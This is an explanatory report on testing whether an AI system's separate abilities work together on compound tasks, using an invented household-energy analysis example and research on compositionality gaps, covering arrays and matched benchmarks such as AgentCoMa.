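# Testing whether an AI system's abilities work together

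## Why a system can pass every separate test and fail the combined task

Most tests of artificial intelligence systems measure one ability at a time, such as finding facts in a text, writing code or doing arithmetic. The work people give these systems usually needs several abilities at once, and good results on the separate tests do not guarantee that the system will do such work correctly. To test whether a system's abilities work together, a tester compares its results on the parts of a task with its results on the whole task and tries to explain the difference. The systems tested are mostly large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text to predict how a text continues and can answer questions and write software as a result.

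### An invented request about energy costs

Suppose an analyst gives a system a folder of files and asks, "In which region did household energy costs rise fastest?" The country has four regions, and the analyst means the rise from 2024 to 2025. Answering the question takes four steps.

The system first has to choose a dataset. Three files in the folder have nearly the same name. One holds household spending on energy, one holds spending by all customers, including shops and factories, and one holds the price per kilowatt-hour. Only the household file has the right data for the question, though the all-customers file is tempting because it has no gaps. The system then has to use the feature descriptions, which explain what each column means, including its unit and coding. The cost column holds the average per household in euros per year. West's value for 2025 is missing, so the system must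 extract it from a prose report, which gives the average West household's bill as 170 euros a month. Last, the system writes code that computes each region's percentage rise and picks the largest.

| Region | 2024 (euros per year) | 2025 (euros per year) | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 1,650 | 1,782 | 8.0% |
| South | 1,500 | 1,590 | 6.0% |
| East | 1,700 | 1,870 | 10.0% |
| West | 1,800 | 2,040 (12 × 170, from the report) | 13.3% |

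The right answer is West. If the system opens the all-customers file instead of the right one, the code runs, handles every row correctly and returns North, up 12%, because factories there signed more expensive contracts. If the system opens the right file but takes the cost column to be monthly, it leaves the report's monthly figure of 170 euros unconverted and enters it next to 1,800. West then appears to have cut its costs by 91%, and the code returns East, up 10%. An analyst who sees only "East, up 10%" has no reason to doubt it. Both cases are silent failures, meaning wrong results that come without an error message or a warning.

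In a separate coding test, the tester would have supplied the right file with clean columns, and the code would have passed. In a separate extraction test, the tester would have asked for West's figure in the report, and the system would have passed with "170 euros a month", which is correct.

Real cases are similar. *Trace Integrity for LLM Data Agents* (2026) describes database queries that run without errors but group the data by the wrong key, and a clinical analysis that selects patients by the date of a visit instead of the date of diagnosis. *ELT-Bench-Verified* (2026) reports a mismatch in units. One column's whole description was "The GNP growth rate of the country." The system computed 0.0441 for Aruba, a sensible reading of "rate", but the answer key had the percentage, 4.41. The description was more at fault than the system. In *Fail Loudly*, Yan, Deng and colleagues (2026) examined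 580 runs in which one data-analysis system had scored zero. In 405 of them, it had delivered a wrong result that looked normal. The most common of these silent errors was a wrong scope or selection of data.

### The basic terms

Choosing the dataset, reading the descriptions, extracting the value and writing the code are component abilities, which a tester can examine one at a time. The whole request is a compound task, which succeeds only if several component abilities work together. The end-to-end score is the share of compound tasks for which the system gets the final answer right without help along the way. Interaction is the difference between performance on a compound task and the performance predicted from its parts. It can be negative or positive, though negative interaction gets most of the attention.

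A system that handles a request like the analyst's is normally an agent, a language model that repeatedly calls tools, such as a file reader, and reads the results before its next step. The software around the model, called the harness, supplies the tools, prompts, memory and retries, and it can affect scores substantially. Yan and colleagues ran the same model in their own harness and in six others. On one set of data-analysis tasks, the model scored 0.723 in their harness and 0.532 in the best of the others. An end-to-end score therefore measures the model and harness together. If the separate tests used the model without the harness, the harness may explain some of the difference between those scores and the end-to-end score.

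### Four causes of failure

When a system fails a combined task, one of its abilities may have been weak on its own, small error rates may have compounded, the abilities may have worked less well together than they do alone, or the task may have needed an ability that nobody listed. Only abilities working less well together counts as interaction in the strict sense, but all four problems lower the end-to-end score, and a tester cannot tell them apart from that score alone.

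The easiest cause to understand is a weak ability. If a system extracts the right figure from a report only six times in ten, it will get the other four wrong however good its code is. In *Law of the Weakest Link*, Zhong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) rated 17 models on single abilities, such as coding, reasoning and tool use, and on pairs of them. Of 58 scores for pairs, 20 lay between the scores for the two abilities, nearer to the weaker one. When they used special instructions to improve the weaker ability, the score for the pair rose substantially, while improving the stronger ability changed it little.

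The other 38 scores were lower than the score for either ability alone. A weak ability does not fully explain this, because it would leave the pair at about the weaker score. Something else lowered these scores, perhaps an interaction between the abilities, perhaps only harder prompts. The researchers used the same mix of easy, medium and hard prompts for single abilities and pairs, but they wrote separate prompts for the pairs, and a "hard" prompt that needs two abilities may be harder than one that needs only one.

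Small errors at each step can add up to frequent failure on the combined task, even when no ability is weak and each works as well in combination as it does alone. A system that gets each of the four energy steps right 95% of the time, with independent errors, gets all four right about 81% of the time. With ten such steps, the figure is 60%. This calculation underestimates the success rate of an agent that notices its own mistakes. *Multi-Step Reasoning with Large Language Models, a Survey* (2024) covers several methods intended to help models do this, including one in which the model checks its conclusion by working backwards from it.

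Interaction is harder to demonstrate. In the energy request, it would mean that the system reads a feature description correctly whenever a tester shows it one, but skips the description when it also has to search a folder and write a program. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) produced a small-scale failure of this kind in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*. They trained a small language model from scratch on made-up facts, each linking one item to another, and on chains that join two facts through a shared middle item. Every fact appeared in training on its own, but only some also appeared inside chains. The trained model could answer a new chain if the second fact had appeared inside other chains during training. Otherwise, its accuracy stayed near chance, although it had learned both facts.

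The researchers traced the failure to which layers of the network looked up facts. The lower layers identified the middle item correctly. For a fact learned alone, they also found the final answer, so the upper layers only had to pass it to the output and never learned to look up what follows from a middle item. When the researchers ran the same layers twice, so that both lookups used them, performance on the failing chains improved substantially. This eight-layer model could do each step separately but not combine them. It was tested in an artificial world, and commercial systems may fail for other reasons.

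In larger models, much of what looks like a failure to combine facts is actually unreliable knowledge of the individual facts. A model may answer a question correctly once and get it wrong when the wording changes. In *Composition Collapse*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) therefore asked for every fact in several wordings and kept only the compound questions whose facts the model had answered consistently. This excluded 15–44% of the cases that an ordinary check of the individual facts would have accepted. Three models with similar accuracy on single facts (88–90%) still differed widely on the remaining two-fact questions, getting 0%, 12% and 47% of them wrong. These figures are rough because each model had only 17 to 25 questions, but so wide a spread is hard to explain by differences in knowledge of the individual facts. Letting the models write out their reasoning reduced failures by a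 factor of three to five.

A combined task can also require an ability that the tester didn't list. In the misread version of the energy example, West's costs fall by 91% in a year. A human analyst would stop to question that number. Questioning an absurd result is a separate ability from choosing a dataset, reading descriptions, extracting data and coding, so a tester who listed only those four would not have tested it.

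*AgentCheck* (2026) reports a test in which five agents had to give India's current population after testers planted a 2011 census figure among the results. Three of the five gave the 2011 figure as current. In a case from *DAComp* (2025), an agent filtered job listings by a column for required education and never considered that the job descriptions held the same information in prose. The resulting sample was biased, which made all the later analysis invalid.

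Adding a hint to the prompt can show whether a model failed because it didn't notice a problem. *ArrivalBench* (2026) tests data pipelines written by agents, many of which are correct on the first run but later fail silently, producing wrong results without an error. With a one-paragraph warning in the prompt, one model's overall failure rate fell from 67.5% to 32.0%, and every pipeline that ran at all was correct. The model could evidently write the right code but hadn't seen the need for it. The same kind of warning helped Anthropic's Sonnet much less overall. Its silent failures fell from 48.2% to 10.5%, but its overall failure rate, which includes crashes, fell only from 51.0% to 44.0%.

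A combined task may require an ability that none of the separate tests cover. If the system is weak in that ability, it can pass every separate test and still fail the combined task more often than those results predict. Interference between the tested abilities would produce the same pattern, so a claim that abilities interact depends on how completely the tests cover the abilities the task requires.

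### Where the measurement comes from

In 2022, Ofir Press and colleagues measured how often a language model answers both parts of a question correctly but gets the combined question wrong. Their paper, *Measuring and Narrowing the Compositionality Gap in Language Models*, tested OpenAI's GPT-3 family, so its result is dated, but most later work starts from it. *Distributional reasoning in LLMs* (Shalev, Feder and Goldstein, 2024), which reused one of the paper's question sets, explains that each question in the set asks for some attribute of a celebrity's birthplace, such as the telephone calling code of the country where the person was born. That example combines two simple questions, one about the person's birthplace and one about the country's calling code. Press and colleagues put the simple questions and the combined one to the models separately.

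They called this the compositionality gap. In this report, the composition gap is the share of items whose parts are all solved separately, minus the share of compound items solved. If a model correctly answers both halves of 80 questions in 100 but the whole question for only 60, the gap is 20 points. Some researchers instead report the share of those 80 questions that the model gets wrong as a whole, which would be 25% if the 60 were all among the 80, so figures from different papers are not always comparable.

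*Multi-Step Reasoning with Large Language Models, a Survey* reports that as GPT-3 models grew, their scores rose on both single questions and two-step ones, but faster on the single questions, so the gap did not shrink. *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* (2024) sums up the early findings the same way. In *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024) later found a possible reason in another model family, Llama 2. Given a phrase such as "the mother of the singer of 'Superstition'", larger models were better at recalling Stevie Wonder internally, but no better at using that to identify his mother.

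The pattern has since changed. Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, measured how often models failed a combined task after solving each of its parts. The failure rate fell from 72% for the smallest Llama 3 model to 39% for the largest, though the last increase in size brought no improvement. It was 49% for OpenAI's GPT-4o and 18% for o4-mini, which reasons before it answers. Newer models do far better than old ones even without written reasoning. Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, reports that GPT-4 answered 9.7% of two-step questions correctly and Gemini 3 Pro answered 60%.

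The size of the remaining gap depends heavily on whether the model has to recall the facts or is given them in the prompt. *ImplicitHop* (Detkov, Karish and colleagues, 2026) tested three open models with reasoning switched off, using only facts that each model could recall individually. The models combined two facts from memory in 37–64% of cases. With the facts in the prompt, they succeeded in 100% of cases, but this fell to 4–29% for chains of six. An agent that looks facts up and writes them down has them in its context, so the specific failure that Press and colleagues found is a smaller worry for it than it was for GPT-3. However, *AgentCoMa* (Alazraki, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found a large gap on tasks that combine a common-sense step with an arithmetic step, even when models wrote out their reasoning.

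### Why testers still test one ability at a time

Tests of single abilities take little work. A tester can write a thousand extraction questions with fixed answers and have a program mark them, or run code against prepared inputs and compare the outputs. The results are also easy to act on, since a developer who sees a low extraction score knows what to work on.

Compound tasks are expensive to mark and easy to mark wrongly. Because their open-ended prompts had no single correct answer, Zhong and colleagues paid experts for 8,400 ratings on a five-point scale. In the first pilot round, two experts gave the same rating only 34% of the time. After three rounds and several revisions of the guidelines, agreement on the full set was 55%. Fixed answer keys can also lead to wrong marks. *ELT-Bench-Verified* re-examined agents' failures on a benchmark of data pipelines and traced a third of the mismatched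 columns to the benchmark; 82.7% of the failed tasks contained at least one such error. The original scores therefore reflected errors in the benchmark as well as any failure by the agents to combine their abilities.

A compound score also does little to show why a system failed. If the system answers "East" to the energy question, the tester knows only that the answer is wrong. The system could have misread the unit, taken a figure from the wrong paragraph of the report, or made a coding mistake, and the end-to-end score would be zero in each case.

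## Listing the abilities a task needs, and why the list stays incomplete

To test the parts of a task separately, a tester first has to list them. The four steps of the energy request came from thinking about a single example, and they left out the step of questioning an absurd result. A tester can make the list more systematically by starting from a published taxonomy of abilities, asking people who do the work, or splitting solved examples into steps.

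### Three ways to make the list

*Measuring Data Science Automation* (Testini, Hernández-Orallo and Pacchiardi, 2025) compares published tests of AI systems using a taxonomy of 16 data-science activities. Six belong to projects with a fixed goal, six to exploration and four to data management. Other people drew up the taxonomy for other purposes, so it includes activities that a tester with one task in mind would forget. It also reveals gaps in the surveyed tests, since none covered all 16 activities and most neglected exploration and data management. For the energy request, the "Evaluation" activity, which includes checking for overlooked issues, would have led the tester to the impossible 91% fall.

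Taxonomies are coarse, though. This one treats selecting, cleaning and transforming data as one activity, so choosing the household file and multiplying 170 by 12 come under the same heading. Writing code has no heading because it is used in several activities.

A tester can learn local knowledge from interviews. For example, an analyst in the energy department would probably warn the tester about the all-customers file. But people leave out what they do without thinking. Someone who has used the household file for years knows that its costs are yearly and may never mention reading the description. The analyst also has the years 2024 and 2025 in mind, although the request doesn't state them.

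The list of abilities also depends on whom the tester asks. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) describes how the makers of GLUE, a widely used set of language tests, chose its tasks. They collected 30 proposals in an informal survey of colleagues, then filtered them largely on practical grounds such as licences and file formats. They presented the final set as a measure of general language understanding, but it had no tasks on pragmatics, the way context changes what a sentence means.

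Solved examples give the most detail about which skills a task needs, and language models can do much of the work of identifying them. *Unearthing Skill-Level Insights for Understanding Trade-Offs of Foundation Models* (2024) inferred skills from explanations that a model wrote for 46,000 test items in 12 benchmarks, which produced hundreds of groups of items that share a skill. Three leading models of the time had roughly equal average accuracy but differed by up to 20% on some skills. For instance, Gemini 1.5 Pro was much better than the other two at computing molar mass and much worse at applying constitutional law.

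A worked solution to the energy request would include the multiplication by 12 that the analyst might forget to mention. But it would open the right file in its first line, so it wouldn't show the decision to reject the other two files, or any check that found nothing wrong. It would also show only one way to reach the answer. Testini and colleagues point out that a language model may be able to explore a large table directly, without the charts a person would draw. A list taken from human solutions can therefore include abilities the system doesn't need.

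| Step in the energy request | Taxonomy | Interviews | Solved example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settle which years the question means | Finds it | Often miss it | Misses it |
| Choose the household file | Broad heading only | Find it | Shows only the right file |
| Read the unit of the cost column | Broad heading only | Often miss it | Finds it if the solution states the unit |
| Take West's figure from the report | Broad heading only | Find it | Finds it |
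| Convert that figure to a yearly one | Broad heading only | Often miss it | Finds it |
| Write the code | Misses it | Find it | Finds it |
| Question an implausible result | Finds it | Often miss it | Misses it |

These entries are judgements about one invented task, and a skilled interviewer would draw out more than the table shows. Still, no method in the table finds every ability, and each misses different ones. It seems sensible to start with solved examples, show the resulting list to people who do the work, and then check it against a taxonomy for abilities that are still missing.

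### How fast the combinations multiply

A tester can form *n*!/(*k*!(*n* − *k*)!) different sets of *k* abilities from a list of *n*. Zhong and colleagues worked with seven abilities, which give 21 pairs. The ADeLe method has 18 rating scales, which give 153 pairs and 816 triples.

Those figures ignore difficulty and order. With three levels of difficulty for each ability, every pair has nine versions and every triple has 27, for a total of 1,377 versions of the pairs and 22,032 of the triples. If the order of the steps matters, each triple can be arranged in six ways, which raises the total for triples to 132,192. A reliable score needs several test items for each version.

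Many combinations of abilities never occur in real work, so a tester can drop them. Published research is a poor guide to which ones to drop, because it reflects what researchers find interesting. *From Isolated Tasks to Structured Capabilities* (2026) counted how often papers on language models study two abilities together. Language understanding and planning appeared together in 446 papers, slightly fewer than chance would produce given how common each topic is. Theory of mind and social reasoning appeared together in only 62 papers, but that was about 31 times as many as chance would produce. Counting the combinations in a sample of the system's own tasks is more work, but it shows which ones occur in practice.

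### Drawing combinations at random

When there are too many combinations to test, the simplest remedy is to test a random sample. *Skill-Mix* (Yu, Kaur and colleagues, 2023) does this with 101 language skills, such as metaphor and the red herring (an irrelevant point that distracts from the question), and 100 topics, such as sewing. Each test item combines *k* randomly drawn skills with a random topic, and the model must write a short text on the topic that uses all *k* skills in at most *k* − 1 sentences. A second model gives the text one point for each skill used and one each for staying on topic, making sense and keeping to the length limit.

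With 101 skills there are about 79 million sets of five, before counting topics. When GPT-4 did the marking, the researchers tested 100 combinations for each number of skills. GPT-4 earned full marks on 94% of combinations of two skills, 52% of four and 29% of six. GPT-3.5 fell from 53% at two skills to 8% at four. Both models are long out of date. The decline doesn't prove that the skills interact, because small error rates on each skill compound as more skills are combined.

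The choice of skills affected the scores considerably. Under stricter marking, which gave no point for a skill if the text mentioned it by name, GPT-4 got full marks on 19% of the six-skill combinations. When the researchers also removed 17 skills that are common in training text, the figure dropped to 8%. A tester who had listed only rare skills would have reported less than half the score. *Skill-Mix* also drew from all its skills equally, although some mixtures may be harder than others. *Can Models Learn Skill Composition from Examples?* (2024), a follow-up, suggests that two rhetorical skills may be easier to combine than a rhetorical and a logical one. To account for this, a tester can draw a fixed number of combinations from each category and each mixture of categories.

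Random sampling needs few runs to estimate an average well, however many combinations exist, but it is much worse at finding rare failures. If a system fails on one combination in a hundred, 100 random draws will miss every failing combination about 37% of the time.

### Covering arrays

Software testers have a more systematic method called a covering array, a list of test runs in which every combination of settings for any two factors, or any three, occurs at least once. The list stays short because each run sets all the factors at once and so covers many combinations. Kuhn, Lei and Kacker (2008), in *Practical Combinatorial Testing*, give an example with ten factors that have two settings each. Of the 1,024 possible runs, 13 well-chosen ones include every combination of settings for any three factors. For ten factors with four settings each, 151 runs are enough, whereas random generation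 needs about 914 for the same coverage.

The energy request has four factors with three settings each, so testing every combination would take 81 runs. The factors are the number of files with similar names, the place where the system can find the unit, the location of West's missing figure, and the calculation. *Covering arrays from maximal sequences over finite fields* (2017) has an example of the same size in which 10 runs cover every pair of settings from different factors. The smallest possible number is nine, as in the runs below.

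| Run | Similar files | Unit stated in | West's 2025 figure | Question asks for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One | Column name | Not missing | Highest cost |
| 2 | One | Description file | In a second table | Largest percentage rise |
| 3 | One | Footnote | In a prose report | Largest rise in euros |
| 4 | Two | Column name | In a second table | Largest rise in euros |
| 5 | Two | Description file | In a prose report | Highest cost |
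| 6 | Two | Footnote | Not missing | Largest percentage rise |
| 7 | Three | Column name | In a prose report | Largest percentage rise |
| 8 | Three | Description file | Not missing | Largest rise in euros |
| 9 | Three | Footnote | In a second table | Highest cost |

The analyst's original request, with three similar files, a description file, a prose report and a percentage rise, is not among the nine runs. Run 7 comes closest, but it has the unit in the column name. Every pair of settings in the original request appears in at least one run; run 5, for example, combines the description file with the prose report. But a system that skips the description only when it has to both sort through three files and read a report would pass all nine runs and fail the analyst's request. Covering every triple of settings would expose this failure, but would require 27 runs.

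Covering larger combinations of factors adds many more runs to such a test than adding factors does. For 20 factors with five settings each, Kuhn and colleagues needed 444 runs to cover all triples and 3,019 to cover all sets of four. With 30 factors, covering all sets of four took 3,749 runs.

An ordinary covering array doesn't vary the order of steps either. *Testing Event Sequences*, a guide by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes a separate kind of array that does. Six events can occur in 720 possible orders, but 10 tests are enough to include every possible order of any three of them.

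Neither kind of array can find a failure that depends on a factor or setting nobody wrote down. Someone also has to work out the right answer for every run, which Kuhn and colleagues regard as the most glaring difficulty. A language model may also pass a run once and fail it the next time, so a tester has to repeat each run before treating a pass as reliable.

Wan and Wang (2026), in *M³-Test*, asked four models questions about images after damaging the image, the wording of the question, or both. Five kinds of image damage and five kinds of typing error, each at four strengths, gave 400 combinations per question. Because they ran all 400, they could check what any shorter test, such as a covering array, would have missed. Of the questions that two Qwen models answered correctly under each kind of damage alone, the models got 26–29% wrong under at least one combination. In one case, neither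 slight blur nor a few misread letters changed the model's answer separately, but together they changed it from "black" to "brown".

A covering array of 25 runs found on average 53% of the affected questions for one Qwen model and 57% for the other. Random choice found about 43%. Starting with the most severe damage found 65–68%, and following an order learned from other models' failures found 80%. Failures often needed a particular kind and strength of damage in both the image and the text, and covering all pairs of factors doesn't guarantee that a run will combine those four settings. The models were small and the factors were kinds of damage, so the percentages may not apply to combinations of abilities. But they are a good reason to look at past failures before building a covering array.

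### Why no list is complete

Raji and colleagues compare tests of "general" ability to a museum in a children's book that supposedly holds everything in the whole wide world. Its rooms are an arbitrary mix, and the last door, marked "Everything Else", leads outside. They argue that any dataset is specific, finite and tied to a context, so adding more tests to a benchmark cannot make it general. They would keep benchmarks, but want each one to test a concrete task with clear limits.

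The same argument applies to lists of abilities, most obviously because the abilities that matter depend on where the system works. A system needs to read units in the energy folder, but not in a folder where every column is a count of people. Grynets, Koziuberda and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Leaderboards*, built their testing software around this problem. Each new application adds attributes to measure, such as retrieval and citation for a chatbot, or tool use and side effects for an agent that handles support requests. The list therefore grows for as long as people find new uses for the models. The setting matters even within one ability, as when a single configuration change improved the sorting of user requests by 4.6 percentage points in one deployment, lowered it by 3.4 points in a second and had no effect in a third.

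Other abilities become visible only after something goes wrong. Nobody would have listed "notice that costs can't fall by 91% in a year" before seeing a system accept such a fall. Deliberately searching for failures helps, but it doesn't complete the list. *Who Tests the Testers?* (2026) examined tests for unsafe tool use by agents and found a larger gap when it searched more systematically. In an email environment with GPT-4o-mini, rules drawn from an existing benchmark failed to cover 32% of the new cases a model generated directly, and 56% of those generated by the paper's more systematic search.

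Finally, abilities can be divided further with no natural stopping point. "Reading the feature description" can become finding the description, understanding the unit and remembering it when the report's figure appears. Each of these can fail separately and be split again. Statistics don't settle where to stop either. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index*, a forum post, tries to infer four underlying skills from benchmark results, but only 6% of the possible results exist, and its model reaches a stable answer only with added assumptions about how abilities are ordered.

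One alternative is an end-to-end test, which needs no list of abilities, only a task and a way to judge the final answer. It includes abilities nobody thought of and lets the system solve the task in its own way. Testini and colleagues describe a contrast between two tests that use scientific datasets. BLADE compares each step of an agent's analysis with several expert solutions, while DiscoveryBench scores only the relationship the agent finally reports. An agent with a sound but unusual method could lose marks in BLADE but get full credit in DiscoveryBench.

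An end-to-end score doesn't show what failed. Someone also still has to choose the tasks, and a hundred end-to-end tasks that all use tidy files will never reveal a weakness with untidy ones. For most purposes it makes sense to use end-to-end tests to find failures and a list of abilities to classify them.

### Whether coordination is an ability of its own

A system that can choose files, read descriptions, extract figures and write code still has to decide what to do first, when to check something and when to stop. This coordination rarely appears on a list of required abilities, perhaps because it produces no separate output. Developers also neglect it when they test agent harnesses, the software around the model. *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests* (2026) examined test coverage of the points where a harness's path depends on a language model. Of the 98 points that control the order of work,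 tests fully covered only 14 and left 62 uncovered, which was worse than for points serving any other purpose. These figures describe tests of the software and don't measure how well models plan.

Whether a tester lists coordination as a component ability changes the conclusions. Poor planning looks like negative interaction if planning is left off the list, but like one weak ability if planning is listed with a low score. Listing it is risky because a tester can explain any failure after the fact as bad coordination, so the label is justified only if a separate test can measure coordination. For the energy request, a tester could describe the folder, ask for an ordered plan without any code, and check whether the plan compares the units before adding West's figure to the table. If low scores on such plans predict failures on new tasks, coordination is a useful component ability. Otherwise,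 the term is only a label for whatever the other abilities don't explain.

In *Why Do Open-Source LLMs Struggle with Data Analysis?*, Zhu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) divided data analysis into data comprehension, code generation and planning, and concluded that planning matters most. They tested mainly small Qwen2.5 models on two benchmarks, using QRData's 411 questions on statistics and causation and 239 tasks from DiscoveryBench.

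For comprehension, the researchers added column names, data types and sample entries to the prompt. This raised accuracy on QRData only from 6.6% to 7.5% for the 7-billion-parameter model, and from 15.1% to 15.8% for the 14-billion-parameter model. In a separate experiment, irrelevant extra tables lowered the smaller model's QRData score from 38.0% to 34.6% and barely affected the larger model. For coding, a 7-billion-parameter version specialised in code scored 36.5% on QRData, below the general version's 39.7%. The researchers also had GPT-4o-mini sort 354 wrong responses. Few came from defective code, and most came from reasoning failures such as a wrong hypothesis or stopping too early.

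They studied planning by training the models further on examples of complete analyses. The choice of examples made a large difference. Training on 1,034 short analyses gave a score of 23.9% on DiscoveryBench, while training on all 5,613 analyses gave 15.0%. With about 2,800 selected examples and short summaries of the reasoning, the 7-billion-parameter model's score rose from 39.7% to 53.8% on QRData and from 14.6% to 22.6% on DiscoveryBench.

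This is a good reason to put planning on the list, but weaker evidence that planning comes first. The researchers changed prompts to study comprehension but retrained the models to study planning, and retraining on whole analyses can also improve coding and comprehension. The information they added to the prompts did not include units or codings, so the experiment provides little evidence about feature descriptions. Accuracy in that experiment was also so low that other weaknesses could have hidden a benefit. The general 7-billion-parameter model had code error rates of 35% on QRData and 54% on DiscoveryBench. It may have recovered from many of these errors, but they are too frequent to treat coding as solved for models of that size.

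### When to stop adding to the list

Since a list can't be complete, a tester needs a way to judge when it is good enough, and a practical measure is the share of observed failures that the list explains. The tester collects failed end-to-end runs, sets aside those that the test caused, and tries to assign each remaining one to a listed ability or combination. The collection has to include silent failures, because they made up most of the zero-scoring runs that Yan and colleagues examined.

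Suppose a tester has 120 failed runs and finds that wrong answer keys account for 20. Of the remaining 100, single abilities on the list explain 60 and pairs explain 25, so the list covers 85% and leaves 15 runs unexplained. If the system accepted an implausible figure in nine of those 15, adding the ability to notice implausible figures raises the share to 94%. The tester then has to repeat the count on new failures, because a list written to fit one set of failures will explain that set. Broad entries such as "poor reasoning" shouldn't count, since they would explain any failure. The tester should be able to use an entry to predict which step, once corrected, would make the run succeed.

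For ordinary work, a reasonable target is for the list to explain 90% of new failures, provided that the rest don't share an obvious cause. This target is a convention, and it should be higher for silent failures with serious consequences. Small samples make the measured share imprecise. If the list explains 90 of 100 new failures, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 83% to 94%.

The same count can show when larger combinations stop being worth the effort. In a NASA database application that Kuhn and colleagues describe, single settings explained 67% of failures, adding pairs raised the share to 93%, and adding triples raised it only to 98%. But in a module of an aircraft collision-avoidance system, tests of all pairs found just 53% of the faults that researchers had planted, and finding all of them took combinations of up to five settings. A tester therefore has to measure how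 large the combinations need to be for each system.

Explaining the failures already seen does not show how many remain unseen, so testers need a second figure, the share of accepted cases that later fail, which Wan and Wang call residual failure. Among questions that had passed every single-damage test and the 25 most severe combinations, it was still 14% for one Qwen model and 11% for the other. Outside an experiment, nobody can run every combination to measure residual failure, but a tester can estimate it by regularly drawing new tasks from the system's real work and checking the answers by hand.

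## Building comparable tests of the parts and the whole

A tester needs a test for each ability and another for the task that combines them. Comparing the results is informative only if the tests differ mainly in whether the abilities must be combined. Often the combined task is also longer, worded differently or marked by another method, and any of these differences can lower its score even if the abilities work together perfectly.

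### Other reasons why the whole can be harder

A compound item contains more work than any of its parts, and the extra work alone can lower accuracy. In *On the Fragility of Tasks under Composition*, Li, Brockmoeller and colleagues (2026) took questions that a model had answered correctly in all three attempts and put several of them, unchanged, in one prompt. The questions were unrelated, so the model had nothing to combine. Even so, the accuracy of Claude Opus 5, a recent Anthropic model, fell by about 7 percentage points on a set of hard science questions when ten of them were put in one prompt.

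The models spent less reasoning on each question when the prompt contained more questions. With *k* questions, the reasoning for each shrank to roughly *k*^*m* of its usual length, where the median *m* across models and datasets was −0.54. For ten questions, that is about 29%. Performance fell most on questions that normally needed long reasoning, and it did not fall substantially on two sets of questions that need little reasoning. A tester who compares a ten-step task with ten separate questions therefore needs a third condition, in which the ten questions share a prompt but don't depend on each other. Only a further drop from this third condition to the linked task is evidence about combining abilities.

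A prompt's wording can create a gap between performance on the parts and on the whole, even when both have the same format. Khandelwal and Pavlick gave models ten examples of a rule and then a new input, with no instruction. In one task, each example paired a number with the result of adding 100 to it and doubling the sum. The model had to work out the rule, and a two-step rule is probably harder to guess than a one-step one. When the researchers added an instruction such as "Add 100, multiply by 2", the gap shrank faster as models grew, and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 came much closer to closing it. Some of the original gap therefore probably came from the difficulty of guessing the rule.

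The scoring method can also affect the result. *When Capabilities Fail to Compose* (2026) reports two sets of scores for models that answer spoken questions. For the first, a program accepted only answers inside the required tags. For the second, a language model looked for the answer anywhere in the text. A prompt that spelled out the steps raised one model's maths score by 41.67 points under the first method, largely because the model used the tags far more often, but its score hardly changed under the second.

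Marking errors can also look like failures to combine steps. *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 354 maths problems chosen because a small model had solved the intermediate steps but not the whole. Depending on the model, 33–48% of the problems were ones where it could do every tested step alone but could not solve the whole, even with help. The range fell to 24–37% after the researchers removed problems where a language model had spotted a marking or format error.

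Lucky answers on the parts also inflate the measured failure rate, so Yu and colleagues asked about every fact in several wordings. Without that stricter check, the rate would have been 2.5–9.8 points higher, depending on the model.

Researchers have made tests of the parts and the whole comparable in two ways. Some write each compound item together with its parts. Others write separate sets of items for single abilities and for combinations, following the same rules on topics and difficulty.

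### Matched items in AgentCoMa

Alazraki and colleagues used the first design for AgentCoMa, a set of everyday questions that each require a commonsense choice and then one arithmetic operation. One question is about tidying a garage that holds 1 power drill, 6 hammers, 3 extension cords, 1 leaf blower and 7 screwdrivers. The question has three forms.

| Form | Information in the question | Question | Answer |
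|---|---|---|---|
| Compound | All tools and their numbers; electrical items go in a weatherproof cabinet | How many items go in the cabinet? | 5 |
| Common sense only | All tools without numbers; electrical items go in the cabinet | Which items go in the cabinet? | Power drill, extension cords, leaf blower |
| Arithmetic only | All tools and their numbers; the drill, cords and leaf blower go in the cabinet | How many items go in the cabinet? | 5 |

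All three forms use the same story and most of the same wording. The arithmetic form gives the result of the first step, so a model that can't tell which tools are electrical can still pass it.

Experts in computing wrote every question by hand. The researchers had first tried using GPT-4o, but its questions gave away the common-sense step. For example, one question about ironing time included the fact that wool sweaters shouldn't be ironed. For each human-written question, a second expert checked that it required everyday knowledge that the text didn't supply and combined a choice with a single arithmetic operation. This expert also solved the question, compared the result with the answer key and noted any ambiguity. If a question failed a check, the experts corrected or rewrote it and repeated the checks. They ended up with 260 questions, 180 of them for the final test.

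The researchers tested 61 open models, whose weights anyone can download, ranging from 1.5 to 141 billion parameters. Median accuracy was above 85% on each step, and the models got both steps right in nearly 75% of cases, but median accuracy on the compound questions was 42%. Every model had a gap, ranging from 13 to 41 points, and the gap was no smaller for models trained to reason.

Llama 3.3 70B, the best of the 61 models on the compound questions, solved both steps for 90.0% of the items and the compound question for 73.3%. In one compound question it got wrong, a fitness app awards a medal for every sports event with at least 20 active athletes. When the researchers asked only which events qualify, the model correctly left out basketball, which has ten players in a match. In the compound question, it counted four basketball games, reasoning that a session can include several matches,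 and awarded seven medals instead of three.

#### Human solvers and other controls

To find out whether the compound questions were simply harder, Alazraki and colleagues gave the test to 45 people with no special expertise, who could not use calculators or search the web. Each person answered 12 questions and never saw two forms of the same item. They got 84.4% of the common-sense steps and 89.4% of the arithmetic steps right. Both steps were answered correctly for 78.9% of the items, and the compound question for 82.8%.

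People probably aren't better at the whole than at its parts. The human figure for both steps combines the answers of two different people, so one careless person is enough to make an item count as wrong, whereas a model's figure comes from the same model twice. Even if the same people had answered both steps, the human gap would still be small, because they couldn't have got both steps right more often than the harder one. They got the harder step right 84.4% of the time, only 1.6 points above their score on the whole. The human scores are uncertain by five or six points either way, because 45 people answering 12 questions each provide just one answer per question, but the models' gaps are much larger than that.

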